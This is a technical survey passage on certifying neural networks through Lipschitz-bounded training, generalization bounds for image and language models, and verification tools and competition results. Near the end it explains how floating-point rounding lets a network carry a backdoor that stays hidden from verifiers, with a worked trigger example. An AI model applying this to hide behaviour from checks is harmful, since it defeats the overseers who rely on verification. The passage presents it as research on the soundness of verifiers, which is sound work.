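Lipschitz bounds certify useful behavior in image classifiers trained for that purpose. Engineers usually make every layer 1-Lipschitz, often with orthogonal matrices, so that the product bound is 1. Orthogonal matrices preserve length in every direction, which also removes the main cause of looseness described earlier, the mismatch between the directions that successive layers stretch most. The training loss pushes the correct class's score to exceed every other score by at least √2 times the radius the engineers want to certify.

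The product bound is too loose to be useful for analyzing a finished network, but it can work well as a constraint during training. Kuang and colleagues trained networks under this bound, replacing ReLU with pairs of sine and cosine functions. For most of the limits on K that they tested, these networks reached a lower classification loss than networks built with more elaborate methods that bound K more tightly.

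The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. The table compares BRONet, a leading model from 2025, with LipNeXt, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson scaled up to 2 billion parameters (*LipNeXt*, 2026). Distances are for pixel values from 0 to 1, and all figures are percentages.

| Images | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
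|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | BRONet | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | BRONet | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | BRONet | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | BRONet | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
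| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

For the CIFAR results, both models were trained on extra images from an image generator, as was BRONet for its ImageNet results. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet model for a radius of 1. It certified 22.4 percent of images, compared with 14.2 percent for an earlier Lipschitz model.

These guarantees are informative. A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable, but its certified accuracy would be only 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 percent on ImageNet. The certificates also apply to the network's final answers on real test images, and an ordinary network of the same size would not qualify for them.

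However, the radii are small. Within a distance of 36/255, an attacker can change one color value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by about two-thirds of a level each. A radius of 1 on a 224-by-224 ImageNet image, spread evenly, is also about two-thirds of a level per value. The certificates rule out attacks that use nearly invisible noise, but they don't cover a sticker on a road sign or a photograph taken from another angle.

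Training for certification also lowers ordinary accuracy. LipNeXt correctly classified 57.0 percent of unperturbed ImageNet images when trained for the smaller radius and 41.0 percent when trained for a radius of 1, while ordinary classifiers exceed 80 percent. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds only about 5 percent to certified accuracy. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

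Randomized smoothing can certify a classifier with any architecture. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and p and q are the shares of votes for the top two classes, the certified radius is

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues show that this is another Lipschitz certificate, with a constant that depends only on the noise. The constant is the same for any weights, so all the information comes from the votes. Estimating the vote shares takes many runs of the network, which makes the certificate probabilistic, and it applies to the majority vote rather than to the original classifier.

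Certificates from Lipschitz-trained networks can also be wrong because of errors in the software that computes them. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the code for GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz training method. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust at a radius of 1.58 on 98.42 percent of a handwritten-digit test set, even though the researchers could fool the model within that radius on an even larger share of images.

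Power iteration, which estimates a matrix's spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix, is a common source of error. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes K too small and the certified radius too large. Gram iteration avoids this error because it approaches the norm from above. LipNeXt has a related weakness, because it trains at reduced precision and uses approximate updates that leave its matrices slightly off orthogonal. Hu and colleagues replace these matrices with the nearest orthogonal ones after each pass through the data, but whether K is actually 1 still depends on the rounding in the finished network.

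## Generalization bounds from weight norms and compression

A Lipschitz certificate shows that a classifier's answer is stable, but not that it is correct. A generalization bound limits how often a network is wrong on new examples from the same source as its training data. With high probability over the random choice of training examples, this error rate is at most the training error plus a penalty. In the bounds discussed here, the penalty depends on a property of the trained weights, such as their size or the length of their shortest known description.

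Low training error alone doesn't guarantee low test error, because large networks can memorize their training labels. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a network on images of digits with random labels of 1 or −1. It got 0.7 percent of the training labels wrong and 50.8 percent of the test labels. A useful bound has to add a large penalty to the training error of this network and a small one to that of a network that has learned a real pattern.

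An error bound above 100 percent is vacuous, and so is one above the error rate of random guessing, which is 50 percent for two equally common classes. For language models, researchers often bound the loss, measured in bits per token. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

### Spectral norms and margins

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a well-known bound based on the size of the weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

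error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + (B/(γ√n)) × s₁s₂⋯s_L × A.

Here n is the number of training examples, B is the length of the longest input vector, and s₁ to s_L are the layers' spectral norms, so their product is the product bound from the previous section. The factor A combines another measure of each weight matrix's size and is at least L^1.5.

As with the certified radius, the ratio of the product to the margin is what matters, because rescaling the last layer changes both by the same factor. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound with the margin but without the product would be invalid, because rescaling could make it arbitrarily small.

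The product of spectral norms is usually enormous. With ten layers of spectral norm 3, it is 59,049. For 60,000 examples and B/γ = 1, the penalty is then at least 59,049 × 31.6/245, or about 7,600, and anything above 1 is vacuous. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed a related norm-based bound for trained networks and got about 314 million percent for a small digit classifier and 3.8 × 10²¹ percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

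The norms may still carry some information. When Bartlett and colleagues divided each training example's margin by their measure of the network's complexity, the results correctly showed that CIFAR-10 is harder than digit recognition and that random labels make both much harder. But Bazinet and colleagues cite evidence that norm-based bounds sometimes get worse as generalization improves.

### Paying for a description of the weights

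A different kind of penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For a model chosen before anyone sees the data, the true error exceeds the error on n random examples by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Training uses the data to choose the model, so the inequality has to cover every model that training might choose.

To arrange this, we give each model h a weight P(h) in advance, with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of δP(h). Setting exp(−2nt²) = δP(h) and solving for t gives a bound that holds for all the models at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

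true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

If a model h compresses to C bits and P(h) is about 2^(−C), then ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69C. A network that fits the data and compresses well therefore has a small penalty.

The PAC-Bayes bound extends this to a network that draws its weights at random from a distribution Q each time it runs. The weights P become a distribution called the prior, which must not depend on the training data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q/P) under Q, replaces ln(1/P(h)). A simple form of the bound is

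error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ))/(2(n − 1))).

With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, a divergence of 5,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) adds about 0.20 to the error bound. A divergence of 1,000,000 nats adds about 2.9, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. A sharper form of the bound helps when the training error is near zero. At exactly zero, it lowers the bound for 5,000 nats from about 0.20 to 0.08.

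Randomness shortens the description of the weights. Storing a million weights at 16 bits each takes about 11 million nats, which gives a penalty of 9.6 and makes the bound vacuous. But if the network tolerates noise in most of its weights, Q can be broad, and the divergence reflects only the precision the network needs.

Dziugaite and Roy used this idea to compute the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks with many more parameters than training examples. Their networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters and learned from 55,000 images to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. After ordinary training, Dziugaite and Roy added adjustable noise to each weight and used gradient descent to minimize the bound. They centered the prior on the random initial weights.

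The bounds were between 16.1 and 22.3 percent, while the noisy networks' error on held-out images was about 3 percent. The divergence was between 5,000 and 9,000 nats for these networks but 201,131 nats for the network with random labels, whose penalty rose to 1.35. The bound is informative because it fails for weights that merely memorize. However, it covers only the noisy network, not the original one.

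### The dispute over uniform convergence

Many generalization bounds rely on uniform convergence, meaning that training error and true error are close for every model in some set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed problems where this approach must fail. Gradient descent finds classifiers with true error below some small ε, but any error bound from uniform convergence is larger than 1 − ε, even if the set contains only the classifiers that gradient descent produces.

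A linear classifier shows how this is possible. Suppose each input has one coordinate equal to its label, 1 or −1, and a million coordinates of random noise with a total squared length of about 200. One step of gradient descent from zero on 100 examples gives weights proportional to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. These weights contain the signal, but also the noise from every training example.

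On a new input, the signal contributes 100 to the score for the correct label. The new noise is almost perpendicular to the stored noise and typically changes the score by about 2, so the classifier is nearly always right. Reversing the noise in every training example gives a data set that was exactly as likely as the original, but each example's own noise now contributes −200, for a total score of about −100. The classifier gets every reversed example wrong although its true error is tiny, so no small uniform limit on the gap can hold for typical data sets.

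*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) replies that one can apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a simpler predictor related to the learned one, and bound the difference between the two. In the linear example, the surrogate could be the learned classifier without the stored noise, since that classifier is right on both data sets. The paper accepts that the learned classifier itself can lie outside any fixed set that has a tight two-sided bound.

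Nagarajan and Kolter's result concerns two-sided bounds. On the reversed data, the measured error is much higher than the true error, whereas a user worries about it being lower. The compression bound above is one-sided, so this example does not refute it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) also reconciles the result with a classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. That theorem concerns whether a class of problems is learnable in general, while Nagarajan and Kolter's examples concern a particular algorithm on a particular distribution.

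### Bounds for language models

These bounds are difficult to apply to text because neighboring tokens are not independent, and because the loss has no upper limit when a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) treats whole documents as the independent examples and caps the loss by mixing a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions.

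The first non-vacuous generalization bounds for language models covered some with over 800 million parameters. But getting these bounds required training the models in a highly compressed form from the start, and the model with the best bound wrote ungrammatical text.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents as data points, using a theorem for dependent sequences. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound can stay informative for a much larger file, so they could use public copies of LLaMA2 that have each weight rounded to about 2 bits and still generate fluent text. The table gives their bounds on the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is wrong. The penalties are rough estimates from the compression formula, at 2 bits per weight.

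| Model | Error bound | Estimated penalty for file size | Bound on loss, in bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 47.5% | 6 points | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 47.9% | 9 points | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 58.3% | 20 points | 6.39 |
| Guessing | 99.99% | – | 14.97 |

The largest model has the worst bound, but apparently only because its file is longer. Without the penalty for file length, the estimated error is about 41 percent for the smallest model and 38 percent for the largest.

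These bounds show more than that a model beats random guessing. For GPT-2 Small on another data set, the bound was 7.6 bits per token, compared with 10.5 for the best bound for a Markov chain, which predicts from counts of short token sequences. However, the theorem covers only new draws of the next token for contexts already in the data, not new contexts.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies. They applied it to Pythia models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, starting at 70 million parameters, but left out the largest model, with 12 billion, because it failed to compress properly. The bound covers a copy of each model with 4-bit weights and slightly smoothed predictions.

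In their worked example with 3-bit weights, the description length is 3 × 0.69/20, or roughly 1/9 of a nat per training token. Multiplying this by the loss from guessing, about 11 nats, gives 1.2. Smoothing adds nearly 0.5, rounding the weights adds 0.1, and variation in the loss adds 0.03, for a total penalty of about 1.8 nats. A model with a training loss of 2 nats therefore has a bound of 3.8 nats.

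As models grow, the terms for rounding and variation shrink, while the largest term stays constant because the data grow in proportion. Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a model absorbs from the area under its training-loss curve. This amount grows more slowly than the parameter count, so a bound based on it keeps improving with scale, although the bound is looser for the Pythia models.

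*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) derives a bound from the number of active features in a learned dictionary instead of the number of weights. For GPT-2 Small, the bound was 14.84 bits with 200,000 calibration samples, barely below the 15.62 bits of guessing. With 32,000 samples, it was 20.11 bits, which is vacuous.

### Charging only for fine-tuning

A bound on a fine-tuned model can treat the original model as fixed and penalize only the change. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) did this for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first used reinforcement learning to train an ordinary adapter, a small set of added weights. They then trained a far smaller adapter to imitate the resulting model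 and rounded the smaller adapter's weights to five levels.

The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percent above the original model's accuracy and within 6 to 11 percent of the small adapter's measured accuracy. The small adapter kept 84 to 97 percent of the first adapter's accuracy, so the guarantee required giving up some accuracy, but standard adapters gave vacuous bounds.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, found the same pattern in five models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, that classify other models' answers as safe or unsafe. On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labeled answers, standard adapters took at least 0.8 million bits to describe. By the simple formula, that alone adds 96 percentage points to the error bound.

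Their most compact adapter for an 8-billion-parameter judge takes only 80 bits, plus a small coding overhead. On BeaverTails, adapters of this type had error bounds between 16.9 and 22.6 percent, and their test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than that of standard adapters.

These bounds apply to the model as used if the developer deploys the compact adapter. They also require the original model to be independent of the fine-tuning examples. This assumption could easily fail for public data sets, because the original model may have been trained on the same examples.

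### Compared with a held-out test

When one finished model is tested on fresh examples, the bound on its error needs no penalty for the model's complexity. With 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, regardless of the number of parameters.

Bazinet and colleagues' results show how much worse compression does by comparison. They bounded the error of an unmodified network by bounding the error of a surrogate and adding a limit on how often the two disagree, which they measured on unlabeled images. They used different methods to bound the errors of different surrogates.

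| Guarantee for the surrogate | Bound on digits | Bound on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Testing on examples not used to train it | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Target network's measured test error | 0.5% | 5.8% |

Even the compression result depends heavily on held-out data. The CIFAR-10 surrogate was first trained on half of the training set, and the bound counted only the size of a later adjustment, about 0.03 kilobytes, which barely improved the surrogate. If the 9,000 unlabeled images had been labeled, testing the target network directly on them would have given a bound of about 7.4 percent.

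Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, proved a generalization bound of 13.0 percent for a ResNet-18 with a test error of 4.7 percent. They repeatedly trained on part of the data and tested on the rest, and their proof uses no measure of the weights.

Compression bounds are more useful when labels are scarce, because the same examples can be used to both train and certify the network. Unlike a test score, they also help explain generalization by connecting it to a property of the weights.

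### What an average leaves open

All these bounds limit average error or loss on data from the same source as the sample. Lamb and colleagues note that the bound must be computed again if the system prompt of the model under supervision or the mix of user requests changes.

Even without such a change, a model with a low average error can fail consistently on one kind of input. A judge with a certified error of at most 16.9 percent could miss every example of one kind of harm, if that kind makes up a tenth of the data. A bound of 2 percent allows a model to fail whenever a particular phrase appears, as long as the phrase appears in no more than 2 percent of inputs.

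The bounds also don't constrain how a network reaches its answers. Two networks with equally long descriptions and the same training error get the same compression bound, even if one applies a general rule and the other relies on a coincidence in the data. Compact proofs, by contrast, use an explanation of how a fixed model works to bound its accuracy.

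## Verifying outputs by bounding every activation

Neural network verification can rule out failures on every input in a stated set, while a generalization bound doesn't identify which inputs a network fails on. A verifier bounds each neuron's activation separately over that set, whereas a global Lipschitz bound reduces the whole network to one number.

### The property as an inequality

The most common property is local robustness. Suppose a classifier correctly labels an image x₀ as a cat. The perturbation set contains every image whose color values all lie within ε of those in x₀, and the property is that "cat" keeps the top logit. For every other class j, this requires

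f_cat(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for every x in the set.

Each difference is a linear function of the last layer's activations, so the verifier can append it to the network as one more layer. It then has to show that the lowest possible value of this output is positive. In practice, verifiers look for a counterexample, an input in the set that violates the property (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it eventually finds either a proof or a counterexample.

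### Bounding a two-neuron network

The two-neuron network from the first section, with a bias of 0.25 added, is small enough to verify by hand:

m(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

Let m be a margin and let x range over [−1, 1]. The true value of m is always 0.25, so m > 0 holds. The interval bound on the difference was [−1, 1], so the interval bound on m is [−0.75, 1.25]. Its lower limit is negative, so this bound can't prove that m > 0.

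This looseness grows quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested digit classifiers with layers of 256 neurons, computing some intermediate bounds with intervals instead of a more precise method. The change shifted the final lower bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

The more precise method was CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input z is always positive or always negative, the ReLU is already a straight line. If z can have either sign, the neuron is unstable. For z between l < 0 and u > 0, CROWN uses

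λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. It is exact at both ends but gives 0.5 at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0.

Substituting the lower line for the first ReLU and the upper line for the second gives

m(x) ≥ 0.25 + λx − (x + 1)/2.

With λ = 0, the right-hand side falls to −0.75 at x = 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With λ = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound is −0.25 everywhere. A refinement called α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent. In deeper networks, CROWN repeats the substitution backward through the layers until only the inputs remain, so that terms from the same input can cancel.

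Zonotopes also track shared terms, but they work forward from the input. A zonotope describes a set of vectors as a center plus multiples of error terms, each between −1 and 1. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) gives the example x₁ = 1 − ½e₁ − ½e₃ and x₂ = 1 + ½e₁ + ½e₂. Each coordinate ranges over [0, 2], so intervals bound the sum x₁ + x₂ by [0, 4]. In the zonotope, e₁ cancels, which narrows the bound to [1, 3]. For the two-neuron network, each ReLU becomes ½x + ¼ + ¼e with its own error term. The x terms again cancel, giving the same lower bound of −0.25.

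The two methods agree because both have reached the limit of relaxing each neuron separately. The smallest convex region containing the graph of this ReLU is the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which allows any output from 0 to 0.5 at x = 0. A method that relaxes each neuron separately, whatever lines or convex shapes it uses, must therefore allow the first ReLU to output 0 while the second outputs 0.5, which makes m equal to −0.25. Salman and colleagues described a "convex relaxation barrier" of this kind in a paper that *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) cites. To get past it, a verifier has to treat several neurons jointly or divide the problem into cases.

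### Splitting into cases

A branch-and-bound verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case. In the example, both neurons receive x, so one split makes both linear. Their contributions cancel exactly in each case, which leaves a margin of 0.25 and proves the property.

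In a larger network, the verifier computes new bounds for each case, sets aside the cases it has proved, and splits the rest again. Meanwhile, a gradient-based search looks for counterexamples. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, uses multipliers β to include each split in the bound calculation, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once.

The number of cases can double with every unstable neuron. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, with proving that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1, so requiring this output to be zero excludes the values in between. ReLU(c − a − b) is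 then 0 if the example condition holds and 1 if it fails. An input that makes all these expressions zero solves the 3-SAT problem, so a complete verifier that was always fast would also solve 3-SAT fast. The theorem concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier.

### Results from the verification competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has compared verifiers since 2020. The 2025 competition had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 in an extended track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 properties (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it decided 94 percent of the regular properties,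 proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
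| ImageNet images (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs (binary weights) | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The overall figure depends on the choice of problems. The sentence classifiers make up almost a third of the properties, and without them the share falls to 91 percent. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a counterexample search and then α-CROWN without splitting, decided 46 percent. But the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet teams removed properties that plain CROWN could prove.

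Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is large, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons stable and makes verification easier. The ReluSplitter benchmark includes rewritten networks that compute the same functions as the originals but have more unstable neurons, which makes them harder to verify. Memory is also an obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores any bounds.

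### Errors in the verifiers

A bug in a verifier can make its proofs wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. In 2026, NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, nnenum had 58, ACT had 10, and CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each. These counts include missing counterexamples, so they aren't all false proofs. A newcomer, Agate, had 955, partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with Claude Code over two months, finished second with no incorrect results.

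The scoring probably misses some false proofs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but the organizers reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox estimates the output range by sampling and optimization, which its developer acknowledges is unsound, yet it received full marks on two benchmarks. On the vision transformers, ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties when no other tool proved more than 123. That benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the properties with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers.

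Two benchmarks test soundness more directly. One encodes 3-SAT problems with known answers, and the other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples hidden where standard searches tend to miss them. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result was on SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team had proposed. The organizers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Certified training and its cost

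Certified training can make a network easier to verify. In addition to reducing the loss at each example, as ordinary training does, it computes bounds on the logits over a small box around the example and reduces the loss for the worst logits those bounds allow. This penalizes both the network's actual sensitivity to small input changes and looseness in the bounds.

Ladner and colleagues include results for classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, which combines a loss computed from interval bounds with a loss on attacked images. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. Certified accuracy is the percentage of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

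| Images | Allowed change per color value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the previous section was about 94 percent accurate, so certification lowers accuracy by roughly 10 points at 2/255 and by 37 at 8/255. The wide network may be as robust as the standard one, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3 percent of its images. The verifier timed out on few images at 8/255, so most of the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy there comes from real counterexamples.

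Changing all 3,072 color values in a CIFAR image by 2/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 111/255. LipNeXt, the Lipschitz-trained model described earlier, certified 55.8 percent of images at nearly that distance and lost less accuracy on unaltered images, though it was much larger and was trained on extra generated images.

### Transformers and language models

Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies activations together, and a verifier also has to handle the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalization with a simpler operation. These models classify about 60 percent of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the properties allow each color value to change by up to 1/255.

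In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2, a much larger model with 124 million parameters. They allowed every entry of the token embeddings to change by up to ε and asked whether the model's top next token stayed the same. Their method approximates the whole network by its slopes at the original input. It builds a zonotope for the 20 highest logits and uses a cruder bound for the other 50,237. The table gives the share of 50 samples that passed and the share for which an attack found no counterexample.

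| ε | Certified | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

These results are not strict proofs, because the cruder bound depends on an estimate of how far the final vector can move. Zhang and colleagues took the estimate from 20 random perturbations and doubled it. When they had earlier multiplied it by 1.5, two certificates turned out to be false. They also give a formula that would make the method sound, but it is far looser. For the last layer of a four-layer toy transformer at ε = 0.005, the formula gave an error bound of about 125, compared with a sampled estimate of 0.06.

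As with the Lipschitz-bounded transformers, the perturbations are too small to cover any change to the text. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different token.

*BEAVER* (2025) uses a language model's output probabilities, rather than bounds on its activations, to compute upper and lower limits on the probability that its response to a given prompt satisfies a constraint. The limits start at 0 and 1. Whenever the method finds a complete response, it adds the response's probability to the lower limit if the response satisfies the constraint, and subtracts it from the upper limit if not. If responses with a total probability of 0.6 satisfy the constraint and others with a total of 0.1 violate it, the true probability is between 0.6 and 0.9. These limits are informative about the model's behavior, but only for that prompt.

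### Probabilistic guarantees

Randomized smoothing, the majority-vote method described earlier, gives only probabilistic certificates, but it works on networks too large for bound propagation because it only has to run them. The certified radius grows slowly with the number of runs. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and all 1,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label. With 99.9 percent confidence, that label's true share of the vote is at least 0.993, which gives a certified radius of 1.23. If all 100,000 copies get the same label in a larger test, the radius is still only 1.91. More noise would give a larger radius, but the network then has to classify noisier images, which usually lowers its accuracy.

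The competition tool NNV offers another probabilistic method for large networks. It is based on conformal prediction, which uses a sample of outputs to estimate a range that will contain most new ones. People usually want a proof to rule out rare failures, which this method can't do.

### What the verified set leaves out

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a 2021 textbook, notes that most earlier work was on local robustness for images. Such proofs can cover extremely small changes to the input. In the competition's MetaRoom benchmark, a typical property requires an indoor object classifier to give the same answer when the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimeter or turns by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted 6. Since some of the properties fail, the certificates are not vacuous, but they tell us little about how the classifier performs as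 a robot crosses a room.

The property must also be stated mathematically. In the sentence-classification benchmark, a small classifier must recognize, for example, whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. The benchmark's designers generated paraphrases of each sentence, converted them into vectors with a language model, and drew the smallest box around the vectors. The task is to determine whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The guarantee also doesn't cover the language model that produced the vectors.

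Another approach describes the inputs with a generator, a second network that turns a few numbers into realistic images. One benchmark generates camera images of a vehicle from its distance and four other numbers, so a proof can cover every image the generator makes for a range of distances. Such a proof is closer to what an engineer wants than one that covers a box around a single photograph, but it applies to real images only if the generator can reproduce them.

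### Real numbers and deployed networks

Attackers can exploit rounding errors when a proof assumes exact arithmetic. In 2020, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* showed how to use these errors to construct adversarial images for digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers that verifiers had certified as robust.

Verifying with higher precision doesn't solve the problem, because the result still describes the network under exact arithmetic. In double precision, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. An attacker can put such a sum inside a network and have a hidden behavior switch on when the result is 0. The exact sum is always 1, so verification under exact arithmetic won't detect that behavior.

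In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks with backdoors of this type that misled every verifier they tested. The attack requires control of the weights and some knowledge of the computer that will run the network. For an ordinary network, a sensible precaution is to prove that the margin exceeds the expected rounding error, not just zero. The paper also suggests fixed-point arithmetic, which allows a firm limit on rounding error.

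Rounding affects the competition too. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has to satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output misses the required value by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

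### Controllers with a bounded operating range

Verification is most informative for small controllers, because their inputs are a few physical quantities with known limits. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of aircraft positions and speeds instead of neighborhoods of recorded flights. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 properties with a limit of 116 seconds each. A quarter of the properties were false, so proving one of the others gives information about the trained network.

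The Cersyve benchmark goes further by covering every state within the controller's bounds. Each problem combines a controller, a model of the system it controls, and a third network that marks some states as safe. The verifier must prove that every marked state meets the safety limits and that the controller always moves the system from one marked state to another. A proof covering a single step therefore shows that a system starting in a marked state stays safe forever. α,β-CROWN proved 6 of the 12 cases and found counterexamples for the other 6. The systems have two to six state variables, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

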